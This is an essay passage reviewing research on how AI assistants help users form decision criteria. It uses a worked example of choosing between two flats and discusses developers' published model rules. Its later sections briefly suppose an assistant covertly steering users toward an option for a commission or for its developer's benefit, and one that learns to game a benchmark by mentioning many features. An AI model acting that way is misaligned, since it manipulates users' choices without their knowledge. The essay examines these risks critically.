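Even with this much help, the average executive named only 36% of the 39 objectives on the combined list, which the group agreed described what the company wanted.

Showing people examples before they list their own criteria can make their lists less complete. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 158 business students what mattered in choosing a school. Students who first saw four examples, mostly about reputation and rankings, later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no examples. The examples may have kept the first group thinking about reputation.

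Another experiment gave 295 students a second chance to add to their list of objectives for an internship:

| What the researchers asked for | Average number added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| The same, after a warning that most people miss over half | 2.77 |
| At least nine more, after the warning | 4.87 |

Students rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones. The warning may have affected those ratings, because it said that missed objectives are just as important. However, doctoral students in a smaller study without the warning rated their additions nearly as highly. An assistant can apparently help a user list many more criteria without suggesting any. Bond and colleagues recommend that people list their objectives on their own, try to double the list, and look at a ready-made list only at the end.

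Helping users find their own criteria takes time, and not everyone likes it. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, build a portfolio on a simulated trading platform. One assistant recommended funds, while the other asked participants to write down their plan and reasons and then commented on what they wrote.

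| | Recommends funds | Comments on the user's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Felt confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said the assistant gave new insights | 67% | 52% |

People were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. With so few participants, the differences in the table are only suggestive, but they show why a company might prefer the assistant that recommends. It is quicker, and people feel more confident when they use it.

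### Assistants that ask but don't explain

In their June 2026 paper, Saracay and colleagues also tested how well language models help people form preferences. Each simulated user had a particular target garment, film or book, but at first knew only a few of their own preferences. Users discovered some of the rest, such as a budget, when the assistant asked a question, and others only after they saw an example or the assistant explained a technical feature, such as a type of fabric. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant recommended five items and the user chose one.

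Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all of a user's preferences from the start, but users ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time when it had to help them form their preferences. None of the five models helped users arrive at more than 54% of their preferences on average, and none explained technical features without being asked.

The two larger models often stopped asking questions too early and started searching. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said clearly. The smaller models typically used all five turns but often repeated features the user already knew about, so longer conversations alone wouldn't solve the problem.

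When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with full catalogue entries, users became aware of 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and chose the right item 46% of the time instead of 36%.

Newer models have replaced these five, but the test has a more lasting limitation. Each user had a fixed target, so an assistant could fail to help but couldn't persuade them to want something else. If a company trained an assistant to do well on this test, the assistant might learn to mention as many features as possible, and real users might adopt some of them as criteria just because the assistant mentioned them.

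### Letting users correct the assistant

An assistant can also infer a user's criteria from their choices and let them correct the result. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. A language model wrote reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films.

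Each participant made 20 choices. After each one, some participants saw three guesses about their preferences, for example that they love action. One group could confirm or delete each guess, and another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The program then looked for the weights $\theta$ that made this total as small as possible:

$$\text{misfit to the choices} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

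Here $\bar{\theta}$ is the set of weights implied by the user's corrections, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the program relies on them. The term with $\lambda$ stops the program from inferring extreme weights from a few choices.

Even without corrections, the ten named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The effect of the corrections was less consistent:

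| | Further gain in accuracy | Preference for the corrected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or delete | 4.5 points | 0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | 2.3 points | 0.64 |
| Films, confirm or delete | −0.7 points (not significant) | 1.07 |
| Films, change the level | 2.6 points | 1.37 |

A positive number in the last column means people preferred the summary that used their corrections. Those who confirmed or deleted guesses about films clearly preferred it, although it predicted their choices no better. A user's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate, and an assistant should also check the summary against new choices. Those choices are an imperfect standard too, since someone may correct "loves action" because they want to watch fewer action films, even if they keep choosing them.

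Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried a more conversational method. A program showed people varied examples and asked for comments. It then estimated which features each person was using and suggested others to consider. Finally, it asked about the example it was least certain about. In one study, 21 people explained what counted as respectful behaviour by an apple-picking character in a simple simulated orchard. In another, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car.

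A language model that read these conversations correctly predicted people's later judgments 68% of the time in the first study, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective part. In the second study the figures were 65% and 53%. People also used the word "respectful" quite differently from one another. The researchers counted 12 features behind their judgments, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set.

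Interviews showed that the program's suggestions had led some participants to change their definition of respect. Participants made the test judgments after the conversation, so the program may have predicted those judgments better partly because participants had adopted its suggestions. Researchers could test this by suggesting different features to different people at random and checking whether people then gave more weight to the features suggested to them.

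### A procedure for the two flats

These findings suggest the following procedure, though none of the studies tested all of it together.

| Step | Alternative | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the user's criteria first | Start with the options | Takes time and effort | Users mostly repeat what the assistant has just said |
| Suggest missing criteria, with a reason from the user's situation | Show everyone a standard checklist | Requires personal details | Everyone gets the same suggestions |
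| Separate facts from importance | Give one overall verdict | More questions to answer | Users can't say whether they learned something or changed their priorities |
| Show how the choice depends on the weights | Name only the winner | Rough guesses can look exact | Users treat a narrow lead as decisive |
| Let the user correct a summary | Infer their priorities silently | Users may approve a flattering summary | The summary doesn't predict their next choices |
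| Return to large decisions later | Settle everything in one conversation | The option may disappear | Users no longer recognise their own reasons |

Suppose the user sends the assistant the listings for flats A and B. Before discussing either flat, the assistant asks what the user wants from a home. The user mentions a short commute, some quiet and a reasonable rent. The assistant says that most people forget roughly half of what matters to them and asks what else matters, but the user can't think of anything.

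The user mentioned earlier that they have dinner with friends every Thursday, so the assistant could ask, "You mentioned Thursday dinners. Does it matter to you how far you live from your friends?" Because the assistant gives its reason, the user can easily reply that the friends are all moving away soon. If the user hasn't mentioned anything relevant, the assistant could ask about a broad area, such as their social life, and let them name the criterion. It should probably suggest only one or two criteria, since each mention of a criterion may lead the user to give it more weight.

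Next, the assistant checks the facts, because they determine how much the weights matter. If rent keeps its weight of 0.2 and quiet has weight $q$, the commute has weight $0.8 - q$. Flat A is five points better on commute and five points worse on quiet, so its overall advantage is

$$D = 5(0.8 - q) - 5q = 4 - 10q$$

The choice flips when $q$ is 0.4. The user gives quiet 0.3, so A wins, but not by much. If the timetable shows that A's commute deserves a 6 and not a 9, the advantage becomes

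$$D = 2(0.8 - q) - 5q = 1.6 - 7q$$

The choice now changes at about 0.23, and B scores higher with the user's original weights. An assistant that asked about quiet before checking the timetable could have led the user to worry about the wrong question.

Suppose the timetable confirms the original score, and the user says that living near friends does matter a little. A scores 2 on this and B scores 9. If the new criterion has weight $f$ and the others shrink in proportion, then

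$$D = (1 - f) \times 1.0 - 7f = 1 - 8f$$

Flat B scores higher once $f$ is above 0.125, so a criterion that the assistant suggested can decide the choice even if it counts for only slightly more than an eighth of the total. The assistant should tell the user this, for example by saying, "Flat A fits what you first told me. Flat B is better if being near your friends matters more than a little, and I was the one who brought that up."

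Users don't need to see the weighting formula, because few people can tell whether a criterion should get 10% or 15% of the weight. The assistant helps more by telling them that the decision is close and what it depends on.

The summary should also show which criteria came from the user and which from the assistant. After the user has corrected it, the assistant can describe two new flats, one near work and one near their friends, and ask which they would choose. If the choice contradicts the summary, the assistant should ask about the difference without assuming that either is right.

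Before the user signs a lease, the assistant could suggest waiting a day or two and then listing their criteria again without looking at the summary. Even a short delay may help, since the shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment faded by the next task. After the wait, the assistant can also use the tests of endorsement. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner may want to wait weeks, while someone buying a T-shirt can skip most of these steps.

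### Whether a list can be neutral

One objection is that no list of criteria can be neutral, because someone has to decide what goes on it and how finely to divide it. For example, the list of internship objectives in the 2008 study had at least four items about getting or choosing a job after graduation, but only one about the internship's pay. A student who ticked all five and counted them equally would give future jobs four times as much weight as pay. A list written by a language model has similar problems. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions may inherit the model's biases.

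The objection is right, but some lists distort a decision less than others. Asking users for their own criteria first makes them less dependent on the list. A company can also draw its suggestions from recent movers, vary their order between users, and use a sponsor swap to check that a commission doesn't affect the suggestions.

Suggesting no criteria isn't neutral either, because the user then relies on whatever comes to mind. Someone renting a flat, for example, might rely on what the letting agent's website emphasised. A more realistic aim than neutrality is for the user to be able to see and undo the assistant's influence.

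### When a user neglects something serious

The procedure shouldn't stop an assistant from giving a clear warning. Suppose flat B has a faulty boiler that may leak carbon monoxide, and the user mentions it only as a reason for the low rent. The assistant should say at once that a leak could kill them and that an engineer must check the boiler before they move in. This needn't impose a new criterion, since the user presumably wants to stay alive and hasn't realised how dangerous the boiler is.

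The job offer in another city is a harder case. Suppose the user has talked only about the salary, although their partner has refused to move. The assistant could ask whether the relationship matters to the decision, or say that it thinks the user is giving the relationship too little weight. A good friend might well offer that opinion. The user can also reject an openly stated opinion more easily than one implied by several paragraphs about loneliness.

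But a friend knows the couple, while the assistant has heard only one side. The assistant may also give the same opinion to very many people, some of whom will defer to it. So it seems best for an assistant to be more forthright when the harm is severe or irreversible and the facts are clear. When the disagreement is mainly about what matters, it can give its opinion once, with a reason, and then help the user with whatever they decide.

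### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that are relevant to this kind of influence. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In a March 2026 explanation of the document, OpenAI said that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It also said it had committed never to use system messages, the standing instructions a company gives a model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

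That commitment would rule out a system message telling ChatGPT to emphasize noise to sell flat B. It doesn't cover a letting agency that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model, or an unintended habit in the model. The Model Spec's general rules are broader. The February 2025 version prohibited an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it counted selective emphasis as steering.

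Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves, to be wary of promoting its own views, and not to influence people in ways that bypass their reason. One warning sign is influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The constitution also asks Claude to be honest when the truth is unwelcome, which leaves room for a frank warning about the boiler or the partner.

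An assistant that secretly promoted flat B to earn a commission would clearly go against both documents. It is less clear whether either applies to an assistant that talks about noise out of habit, because it has no agenda and might be comfortable disclosing an emphasis that it doesn't know has any effect. Neither document specifies how much attention each criterion should get, so a company would still need to test its assistant for such habits. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

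The rules may also conflict with a developer's interests. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany criticises the constitution for not addressing possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to building trust in information. Such a conflict could arise if a user asked Claude whether to pay for a Claude subscription or use a cheaper rival. Claude could follow the procedure for the flats, but Anthropic would gain if Claude emphasised quality over price.
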